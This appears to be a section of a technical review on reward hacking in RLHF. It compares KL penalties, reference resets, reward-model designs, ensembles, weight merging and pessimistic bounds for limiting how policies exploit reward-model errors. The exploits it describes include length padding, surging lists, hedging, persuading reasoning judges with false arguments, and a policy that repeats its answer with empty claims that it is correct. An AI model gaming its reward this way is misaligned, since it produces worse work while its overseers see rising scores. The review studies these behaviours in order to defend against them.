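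It also requires developers to train the reward model in a particular way, so they can't use somebody else's finished model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method without this requirement. It gives less weight to a response if a small change to the reward model's final layer would switch training from encouraging that response to discouraging it, or vice versa. In most settings on summarisation and instruction-following tasks, the method had a higher win rate under a gold model than Dai and colleagues' method and the other baselines.

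### Moving or dropping the reference

Developers can also periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy during training. This lets the policy keep improving after the original penalty has stopped its progress. But if the reward model stays frozen, each reset also weakens the protection against exploitation.

After the first phase, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score. If that policy becomes the new reference and training again runs to the optimum, the result is proportional to π_ref · exp(2r/β). After k phases, the result is the same as a single phase with a penalty of β/k. Ten phases at β = 0.1 allow as much exploitation as one phase at β = 0.01, even though the KL divergence from the latest reference might look modest each time. Chi-squared penalties have the same weakness. The bad response type that grew 13-fold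 in one phase would make up about 2.4% of outputs after three. Resetting the reference is easier to justify when developers have also retrained the reward model on the current policy's responses, because the new reference is then close to the new data.

The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues still gives the KL-penalised objective as standard RLHF, but NVIDIA omitted the penalty in its 2026 runs on expert-built tasks. Dropping the penalty saves computation, since it requires running the reference policy on every response. Dropping it is safer when a program checks the answer than when a language model grades against a rubric. A correct check for a numerical answer works equally well on unfamiliar text, whereas a language model's grading can become less accurate as the policy's writing changes.

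## What makes a single reward model harder to exploit?

Limiting the policy does not correct the reward model's errors. Developers can also try to train a reward model with fewer errors to exploit, but they need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. They usually measure accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher.

### What accuracy leaves out

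A reward model's accuracy measures only whether it ranks pairs of pre-selected responses correctly, while optimisation also depends on how far apart the scores are and reaches responses that no test set contains. An error on one response in 100,000 barely changes accuracy, yet the optimal policy in an earlier example produced that type of response 97% of the time.

If the only errors are independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy does determine how much of a gain in score is real. Let a be the accuracy on random pairs of responses. The real share of the gain is then

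sin²(π(a − ½)).

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) calculated numerically that a reward model delivers 35% of its apparent gains when it is right 70% of the time, 65% when it is right 80% of the time, and 90% when it is right 90% of the time. They then tested how well accuracy predicts the results of optimisation.

The researchers trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gold reward gained by optimising against the proxy by the gain from optimising against the gold model itself. The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO with no KL penalty. Proxies with similar accuracy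 could behave very differently. In best-of-n tests, the gold reward hardly fell with one gold model, but fell for nearly every proxy with another.

Accuracy is therefore informative, but it was less predictive under PPO, which optimises harder. These ten reward models also differed only in random label noise, the kind of error that accuracy should capture best. Reward models with different systematic biases may be harder to compare by accuracy.

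Test sets predicted PPO results slightly better with five responses per prompt instead of two, with the correlation rising from 0.64 to 0.67. Pairs whose preferred response ranked near the top also predicted PPO results better, probably because PPO pushes the policy towards such responses.

### How far benchmarks predict training results

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, became less useful as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unused questions from real users. In most of its categories, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

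The researchers had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction-following. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' benchmark scores, but best-of-16 moves the policy only about 1.8 nats from the original. They then used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Low benchmark scores identified the poor reward models, but decent ones scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies.

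Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model.

Even the PPO results provide little evidence about resistance to exploitation, because the researchers reported each policy's best intermediate checkpoint. A reward model that fails soon after that checkpoint would look as good as one that stays reliable for much longer.

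### Forecasting the effect of a change

A benchmark gives a reward model the same score whatever policy will train against it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, instead predict how a particular policy will react when developers change its reward model. They sample 16 responses per prompt from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models. For any feature of a response, such as its length, the forecast is

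change in the feature ≈ κ · Cov(feature, new score − old score).

The covariance is calculated within each prompt and averaged over prompts, and κ reflects how far training has progressed. This is the Price equation applied to the difference between two reward models.

The researchers tested the forecast on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy that had already trained for 600 steps against a flawed reward model. They made eight versions of that reward model, each with a different mix of higher and lower values for headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They fixed their forecasts before training began. With two of the versions, responses grew until many hit the length limit, so the main analysis covers the other six. The forecast was consistent across starting policies for 20 changes, and it predicted the direction of all 20 correctly. It explained 82% of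 the change in formatting and length after 200 steps. For three real upgrades to the reward model, it explained 66%.

Predicting exploitation was harder. The same calculation ranked the six edits almost perfectly by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward over steps 20 to 30 (rank correlation 0.94). By steps 160 to 200, the ranking had largely reversed (−0.77), so a developer who compared the edits in a 30-step trial would have ranked them wrongly for the longer run. The three real upgrades kept their order, so the reversal is not inevitable. These results come from one small policy, with two other reward models as the gold standard.

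### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two output layers, one for length and one for quality, and trains their sum to predict people's choices. An extra loss strengthens the length score's correlation with the number of tokens and weakens the quality score's. Another keeps the weights of the two layers orthogonal, so that they draw on different features. Developers then train the policy on the quality score alone.

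The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. However, when people had chosen the shorter of two answers, the quality score was higher for that answer only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for an ordinary reward model. Since people chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, these accuracies imply that the quality score was still higher for the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The loss measures correlation across answers to different prompts, so it doesn't directly control which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

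The method still helped in training. GPT-4 compared answers from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, trained with PPO and a simpler algorithm, with those of the starting policy. Because GPT-4 also favours longer answers, policies were compared at similar average answer lengths. At every average length above 210 tokens, training on the quality score produced better policies than training on an ordinary reward model, even with tuned length penalties and reward caps added to the ordinary runs. Eight students also preferred the answers of policies trained on the quality score. This is good evidence that the method reduces padding during reinforcement learning, but the runs lasted only about 700 steps and the experiments tested no other bias.

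### Discarding irrelevant information

Listing every bias in advance is impractical. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, instead penalise the reward model for all the information it keeps about a response. Their reward model first turns the response into a set of random numbers, each with its own mean and variance, and then calculates the score from these. Training maximises

log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − λ · (KL cost of both responses),

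where the KL cost measures how far the random numbers are from standard normal noise, and λ sets its price. If one of the numbers has a variance of 1 and a mean of m, it costs m²/2 nats. Noise with a mean of 0 is free but carries no information, while a mean of 2 costs 2 nats. The reward model therefore has a reason to keep a feature only if it improves predictions enough to cover the cost. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), a later paper on the method, uses the same objective.

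Miao and colleagues tested the bottleneck using PPO, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With an ordinary reward model the same size as the policy, the gold reward fell late in training, especially when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the bottleneck, the gold reward kept rising with or without wrong labels. This is one of the more demanding tests of a single reward model because training continued past the point where the ordinary one failed.

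The bottleneck may also help developers decide when to stop training. Responses from overoptimised policies tended to be outliers in the compressed representation, and the researchers used this to build a warning signal that doesn't need a gold model.

The main weakness of the information bottleneck is how it defines relevance. Its objective treats any feature that helps predict the labels as relevant, including length and agreement with the user. The bottleneck is therefore well suited to removing accidental details that a reward model has memorised from noisy data, but much less suited to removing a consistent bias in people's choices.

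### Sparse, non-negative scores

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score from about 1,000 factors:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Here θ measures how strongly each factor is present in the response, and Φ is the factor's weight for all responses; both are non-negative. The reward model learns a probability distribution for each value instead of a single number, and a penalty pushes most values towards zero. This is meant to keep a few meaningful factors and remove shortcuts such as length. The method adds only 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

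On a set of comparisons in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. But reducing this correlation did little to improve accuracy, which rose only from about 34% to 36%, so the new reward model still usually gave the worse answer a higher score.

The factors are easier to inspect than an ordinary reward model, and one of the 20 with the largest weights looks exploitable. It was most active on bad refusals, such as declining to explain how to blow up a balloon. Because no factor can lower a score, this one raises the scores of such refusals.

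The best evidence on overoptimisation comes from best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, a KL divergence of about 5 nats. At the larger values of n, the ordinary reward model's choices got worse according to a gold model, while the new reward model's choices stayed in line with the gold reward. The evidence from PPO is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two policies for one pass through 20,000 prompts and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting policies, but the individual scores in their table give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Nearly all of the larger gain comes from two benchmarks, one on trivia and one on reading comprehension.

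Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the trained and starting policies. On average, they preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the starting policy 31%. No human evaluation compared the trained policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model, so it is unclear how much the new design contributed to this result.

### Coarser scores

Many questions have several equally good answers, but reward models rarely give them equal scores. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models*. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, but Skywork V1, a popular reward model, scored them −1.3 and −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score. Oversensitivity rewards the policy for differences unrelated to quality.

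Their remedy is to group similar scores and replace every score in a group with the same whole number. They run the reward model four times on each response, switching off a random 2% of its internal units each time, and estimate uncertainty from the spread of the scores. Two responses can share a group only if their scores are likely enough to be within a set distance of each other. Suppose that distance is 10, the required probability is 80%, and each score has a standard deviation of 3. Scores 4 points apart have a 92% chance of being within 10 points and can share a group, while scores 8 points apart have a 68% chance and can't.

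The method works with an existing reward model and slows policy training by about 15%. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that if the error in each score is less than half the gap between neighbouring levels of quality, suitable cut-offs remove every spurious difference and keep every real one. A larger bias can still shift the reward by a full step.

The method was tested on a reward model with a known bias, trained on data in which 80% of the comparisons favoured following instructions and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores first improved, then filled its answers with hedges and became worse at following instructions. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept most of its ability.

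They also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against four existing reward models, with three runs per setting. The table shows average scores on a mathematics benchmark, where the starting policy scored 47.2.

| Reward model | Raw scores, weak KL penalty | Grouped scores, weak KL penalty | Raw scores, strong KL penalty | Grouped scores, strong KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
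| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Grouping helped most where training on the raw scores made the policy worse, but in those cases the policy still ended up below its starting score. Across three benchmarks, the researchers count 10 clear improvements and no clear declines in 24 comparisons. They treat the drop from 51.6 to 33.4 as inconclusive because one of the three runs collapsed, which made the average very uncertain.

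These results also show how accuracy can mislead developers choosing a reward model. On questions with several right answers, GRM scored every right answer above every wrong one 83% of the time with raw scores but only 35% with grouped scores, yet the grouped scores trained the better policy.

### Reasoning before scoring

A reward model that reasons in writing can rework a calculation or check an instruction before it gives a score. In mid-2025 results from Malik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model prompted to act as a judge, picked the right mathematics answer 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.6% for Skywork V2, the best reward model overall. Skywork V2 was much better at rejecting off-topic answers, at 98.4% against 80.5%. Newer judges are more capable, but benchmark scores alone are not enough to tell how reliable they remain as training targets.

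In the story-writing experiments from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the larger policies eventually got worse under reasoning judges but not under judges that answered immediately. Reasoning therefore did not prevent exploitation there and may have made it worse, although it is unclear how reliable the gold judge was. Reasoning also gives a policy something new to influence, since the judge can adopt a persuasive but false argument from the response in its analysis.

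### Biases that nobody named

Removing one bias can push the policy towards another. Wang and colleagues investigated why their ranking of edits had reversed and found that the late growth in the gap between proxy and gold reward came from outside the five features they were tracking. Policies moved furthest from their starting point after edits that made headers less valuable. In a follow-up test, policies again moved further after a cut than after an equal rise, but the gold reward did not fall with distance, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

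Methods that don't target a specific bias have a similar gap, because each relies on a general rule for what to ignore. Flattery can pass through a bottleneck if it helps predict people's choices, and it can survive grouping if it raises the score enough. A better rule leaves fewer errors to exploit, but the remaining errors stay fixed throughout training.

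## Do ensembles of reward models catch one another's errors?

A policy trained against one reward model can exploit any response that the model overrates. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so the policy can exploit a response only if enough of them overrate it. Ensembles therefore help only to the extent that their members make different errors.

### Three ways to combine the scores

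Coste and colleagues tested three rules for turning several scores into one reward. The first takes the mean and the second takes the minimum. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − λ · variance.

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the price of disagreement. In this invented example, five reward models score three responses:

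| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, fools four models | 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.2 | −1 | 0.92 |
| Bad, fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the second response above the sound one, because four large errors outweigh one correct score. The minimum ranks the sound response higher, and so does the variance rule for any λ above 0.27. Every rule fails on the third response. Its variance is zero, so the error can't be detected from the ensemble's scores.

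The minimum and the variance rule are both pessimistic, since they lower the reward where the members disagree, regardless of which members are right. If the second response were excellent and the fifth model had scored it too low, the mean would be correct and the two pessimistic rules would reject a good answer.

Pessimistic rules also need scores on a common scale. Because comparisons don't fix a reward model's zero point, one member could score every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others. If the first model in the example does this, the minimum is −2 for the second, bad response and −3.5 for the sound one, so the minimum rule picks the bad response. The variance rule does too, scoring the bad response −1.28 and the sound one −1.5. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls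 the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

### Five models that differ only by seed

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, starting from the same pretrained model. They varied only the random seed, which determined the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The main experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion and a gold model with 7 billion.

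In best-of-n sampling at n = 12,500, the largest n tested, ensembles achieved up to about 30% more gold reward than the average single reward model, and up to about 75% more when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. These gains include any gold reward the single models had lost since their peaks, so a developer who knew when to stop increasing n would gain less from an ensemble. Gold reward never fell as n grew for ensembles that used the minimum or the variance rule, but with noisy labels it eventually fell for those that used the mean.

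Overoptimisation was harder to prevent under PPO, but the ensemble made a much smaller KL penalty sufficient. Without a penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, which left the policy with a clearly lower gold reward.

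The spread of the members' scores helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when a policy was trained on their mean, which is consistent with the policy moving towards responses that some members overrate. With the variance rule and λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%.

The results did not depend on careful tuning. Most reasonable values of λ worked. Ensembles of four performed about as well as ensembles of five and noticeably better than ensembles of three. The pessimistic rules still helped when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

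### Equal accuracy, different scores

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may share errors that come from it. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

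The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Their scores differed much more on the responses that optimisation selected. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it assigned rose by 2.21 points. The average rise was 1.96 points when models with the same pretraining seed scored the summaries, and 1.68 points when models with other pretraining seeds did.

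Given the same 64 summaries, two reward models chose the same one about 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time if they did not. During RLHF, the ensemble members' rankings of the policy's responses diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter reward models and again selected the best of 64 summaries. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary beat one from the starting policy. Summaries selected with single reward models won 85.3% of the time.

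| Combination rule | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

The source of the differences between ensemble members mattered more than the method of combining their scores. On this task, the pessimistic rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models, perhaps because small models make larger individual errors.

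Even the more varied ensembles only partly prevented exploitation during reinforcement learning. With 220-million-parameter reward models on the Reddit task, the researchers lowered the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01. The larger model's average score for the policy's summaries fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the mean of five separately pretrained ones. Ensembles of bigger, separately pretrained models showed no such decline by this measure, but the larger model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. Judgements by PaLM 2, a separate language model that was not trained on that data, showed more cases where further optimisation made the responses worse.

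### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific patterns that policies had developed from training against ensembles of separately pretrained reward models. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After RLHF, about half of the policy's responses did.

On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original post, although people had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries or for more copying. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves fewer claims that could be wrong.

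These measurements used the mean of the members' scores. Three of the five members produced the same surge in lists when each was used alone to train a policy, so the mean reflected a majority of the ensemble. Using the lowest score instead might have limited lists more, but it would not help where all five members reward the same thing.

The earlier example of answer length shows how that can happen even when the members' scores differ. In that example, a reward model fitted a straight line to answers of 100 to 300 words, while true quality peaked at 400 words. Suppose five such models give the same score at 200 words, but their slopes are evenly spaced from 0.4 to 0.6 points per 100 words. Their scores move further apart as answers get longer, but all five still score an 800-word answer 1.6 to 2.4 points above a 400-word one. Taking the minimum score therefore still ranks the worse answer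 higher. The variance rule with λ = 0.5 reduces the longer answer's average lead of 2 points by less than 0.1.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain their results similarly. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but they tend to underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation pushes the policy into that region, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

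### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, and do the same in PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The measurements conflict less than these conclusions do, because performance also declined in the first paper's PPO runs without a KL penalty.

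The two studies differ mainly in the kind of error in their data. The only errors in the labels used by Coste and colleagues were random flips, which contain no pattern that every member could learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for the assistant and Reddit tasks, and these do contain patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. Each member can learn such a pattern, and the policy can then exaggerate it.

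The two papers also measured success differently. Coste and colleagues scored policies with a gold model, so if that model favoured lists, a policy that filled its answers with them would appear to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues counted the lists directly. They also trained each policy for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, while most of the PPO runs by Coste and colleagues lasted 3,000 steps. The longer training gave policies more time to find errors that the ensemble members shared.

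For a developer working with human labels, the second paper is the better guide. The first gives good evidence that ensembles are effective against errors specific to individual models, which are common in small reward models trained on noisy labels.

### What correlation does to an ensemble

The value of an extra reward model depends on how strongly its errors correlate with those of the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each of J models has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the error of their mean has variance

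σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

Five models with uncorrelated errors reduce the variance to 0.2σ². If the correlation is 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². Equivalently, J models with correlation ρ are worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models, which is about 1.7 for five models with a correlation of 0.5.

Selection then magnifies whatever error is left. Write v for the variance of the mean's error. If the errors are normally distributed and average zero, the response with the highest score out of K is overrated, on average, by at most

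√(2v · log K).

With σ = 1 and K = 1,000, this bound is 3.7 points for a single model, 1.7 for five models with uncorrelated errors and 2.9 for five with a correlation of 0.5.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a more optimistic theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As the number of reward models n grows, the true reward of the optimal KL-penalised policy for their mean approaches that of the optimal policy for the true reward. The gap shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many models. The theorem assumes that training runs are independent and that their errors average out to zero for every response. If every run overrates a response by the same amount b, the mean converges to the true reward plus b, and a policy can exploit b just as it would with one model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave the effect of such systematic biases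 to future work.

Disagreement can't reveal a shared error either. In the model that Afrin and Shihab use, the expected variance among the members' scores is

σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J,

provided the members share a common zero point. As the correlation rises, this quantity falls while the error of the mean grows. An ensemble can therefore look most certain when averaging has helped it least.

No statistic computed only from an ensemble's scores can show whether every member overrates a response. Any set of scores that fits a good response also fits one that is 2 points worse and that every member overrates by 2 points more. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as human judgements or an answer key.

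### How independent are real judges?

Afrin and Shihab estimated these correlations for reward models from several model families and found that four of them were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That implies an average correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate is rough because it treats another learned judge's scores as true quality. Random noise in those scores looks like an error that all the ensemble's members share, which makes the members seem less independent than they are. Any bias the judge shares with them goes undetected, which makes them seem more independent.

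Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles of up to five judges on school-level maths problems with known answers. The judges chose among up to 32 answers that a small language model wrote for each problem. Using the mean of five judges' scores gave a correct answer on 12 of 120 test problems. Using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty gave 13 each, and the best single judge gave 9. These differences are too small to establish which rule is best.

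Groups of five judges chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges, averaged over all possible groups (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). They also overrated their choices less. Ensembling therefore helped a little, but there was limited room for improvement because the small model rarely produced correct answers.

Afrin and Shihab tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for a given ensemble, using the answer key and a second judge to estimate the shared error. With 80 problems, the guarantee was too loose to be useful, and they calculate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

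Judges from different developers can still be exploited by the same policy. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school-level maths with no answer key. The reward was the log probability that a language model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. At first, the policy judged its own answers. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its answer and add empty phrases declaring it correct.

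Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges, namely the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy found templates that received high rewards from most of the judges.

This is strong evidence against relying on variety alone, because averaging logarithms already gives a dissenting judge extra weight. If three judges assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it 0.1%, the ordinary average is 74%, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 18%.

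### Merging several models into one

Ensembles also need more computing resources, because every member has to score every response the policy produces. Merging the members into one model avoids this. The table shows the resources each method needs relative to a single reward model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) measured the figures for the ordinary ensemble and the merged mixture of experts, using models with 1.1 billion parameters. The other two rows follow from how the methods work.

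| Method | Training the reward model | Scoring a batch of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four, shared pretraining | 4 | 4.04 |
| Ensemble of four, separate pretraining | About 4, plus pretraining each model | About 4 |
| Average of four models' weights | About 4 | 1 |
| Merged mixture of experts | About 2 | 1 |

Producing responses and updating the policy also take computation, so using an ensemble of four reward models makes a whole RLHF run less than four times as long. For a modern language model, pretraining each member separately takes by far the most computation. Training members on different data, for example in successive rounds of RLHF, adds variety with less computation.

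*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained model, using different settings and data orders, and then averages their weights. Averaging works because the shared starting point leaves the fine-tuned networks similar enough that networks with weights between theirs also perform well. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one.

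Averaging the models' weights differs from averaging their scores. In a simplified model from the same paper, if a fraction p of training runs learn to use some feature of a response, averaging scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging weights gives it a weight proportional to p². A feature that 20% of runs learn keeps 20% of its weight when scores are averaged, but only 4% when weights are averaged. Weight averaging therefore suppresses features that only a few runs learn, such as memorised labelling errors, more strongly than an ordinary ensemble does. But a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods, so neither would remove a shared bias towards length.

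Ramé and colleagues tested weight averaging on summaries of Reddit posts. A policy trained against averaged weights won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against a single reward model, as judged by the language model that had supplied the preference labels. When a larger reward model was used as a check, quality eventually collapsed in both cases, but the collapse came later as the number of averaged models rose from two to ten. Weight averages of two models also outperformed the ordinary ensembles tested, which had only two members to save computation.

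Fu and Xue build variety into a single training run. They start from one fine-tuned language model and make eight copies of each of several layers. One copy, or "expert", is always active, and a router chooses which of the other seven process each token. After training the model on preferences, they average each set of eight experts into one ordinary layer, giving the always-active expert 75% of the weight and learning how to divide the rest among the others.

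Under PPO, merged models whose routers had used four or six experts at a time generally led to higher gold reward than ordinary ensembles of four or a weight average of three, though gold reward still declined after its peak. When GPT-4.1 nano compared answers from the resulting policies, the six-expert version beat the policy trained on an ensemble's mean in 22.0% of comparisons and lost in 17.6%, with the rest tied. The four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. This is weak evidence of better quality than a plain ensemble, so the stronger argument for the method is that it needs less compute. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models, which makes it a poor test for biases in that data.

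Merging loses two advantages of an ensemble. Weight averaging requires shared pretraining, so it can't use the separately pretrained members that performed best in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. A merged model also produces only one score per response, so the minimum and variance rules, which depend on disagreement between members, can't be used.

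## Do pessimistic reward estimates prevent exploitation?

The minimum and variance rules for ensembles are forms of pessimism, which means optimising a value that the preference data can support, usually a lower bound on the true reward, instead of the reward model's best guess. Under a lower bound, a response that scores 3 ± 0.5 ranks above one that scores 4 ± 3.

### Why a lower bound helps

Write J(π) for a policy's average true reward and Ĵ(π) for the estimate of it. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the estimate, and π* a good policy to compare it with. The shortfall of π̂ is

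J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. Exploitation appears in the last bracket, which is the amount by which Ĵ overestimates the value of the trained policy, π̂. If Ĵ is a lower bound on the true value of every policy, this bracket can't be positive either, so the shortfall is at most the amount by which Ĵ underestimates the value of π*.

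Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this argument into a theorem. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their example has four responses and two features that matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
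|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The dataset compares A with B many times and B with C only once. B is much worse than C, but under the Bradley–Terry model a person chooses B over C 27% of the time. If the person chooses B in that single comparison, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and the policy that maximises the fitted reward picks A or B, each at least 1 point worse than D. More comparisons of A with B don't help, because both have the first feature, so comparing them gives no information about its weight. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large the dataset is.

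The pessimistic method considers all the weights that fit the data nearly as well as the best ones, and scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them. This score equals the fitted reward minus a penalty for relying on features that the comparisons measured poorly. The penalty on A and B stays large because a single comparison determines the weight of the first feature. D appears in no comparison, but it differs from C only in the second feature, which every comparison of A with B measured. Its penalty therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, and with high probability the method's loss shrinks at the same rate.

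The theorem's coverage condition requires the comparisons to measure the features that π* relies on. They need not cover bad policies, since the penalty steers training away from those. If few comparisons measured the features that the best responses depend on, the guarantee is weak and pessimistic training may avoid those responses.

The argument for pessimism is strong in principle but hard to apply to a language model. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not run directly on a neural network, and suggest the usual KL penalty as a rough substitute. Their proof also requires the lower bound to hold for all policies at once. An approximate lower bound from a frozen reward model is another static score, so a policy can exploit its errors too. For example, if the bound is too high for 1% of responses, a best-of-1,000 search will sample about ten of them.

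### From the mean to the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual ensemble rules from a single formula. Suppose the reward model gives a probability distribution p over a response's possible rewards, such as five ensemble scores with equal weight. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

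min over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

To solve this, let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which moves weight towards low rewards. The total can then be rewritten as

β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The first term is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so the effective reward is

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The bad response that four of five reward models overrated had scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, an average of 2.2. With β = 1, the adversary raises the weight on the −1 from 20% to 93%, which lowers the average to −0.73. The penalty for changing the weights adds back 1.27, so the effective reward is 0.54. The good response scored 1.5 with every model, so its effective reward stays at 1.5 and it now ranks higher.

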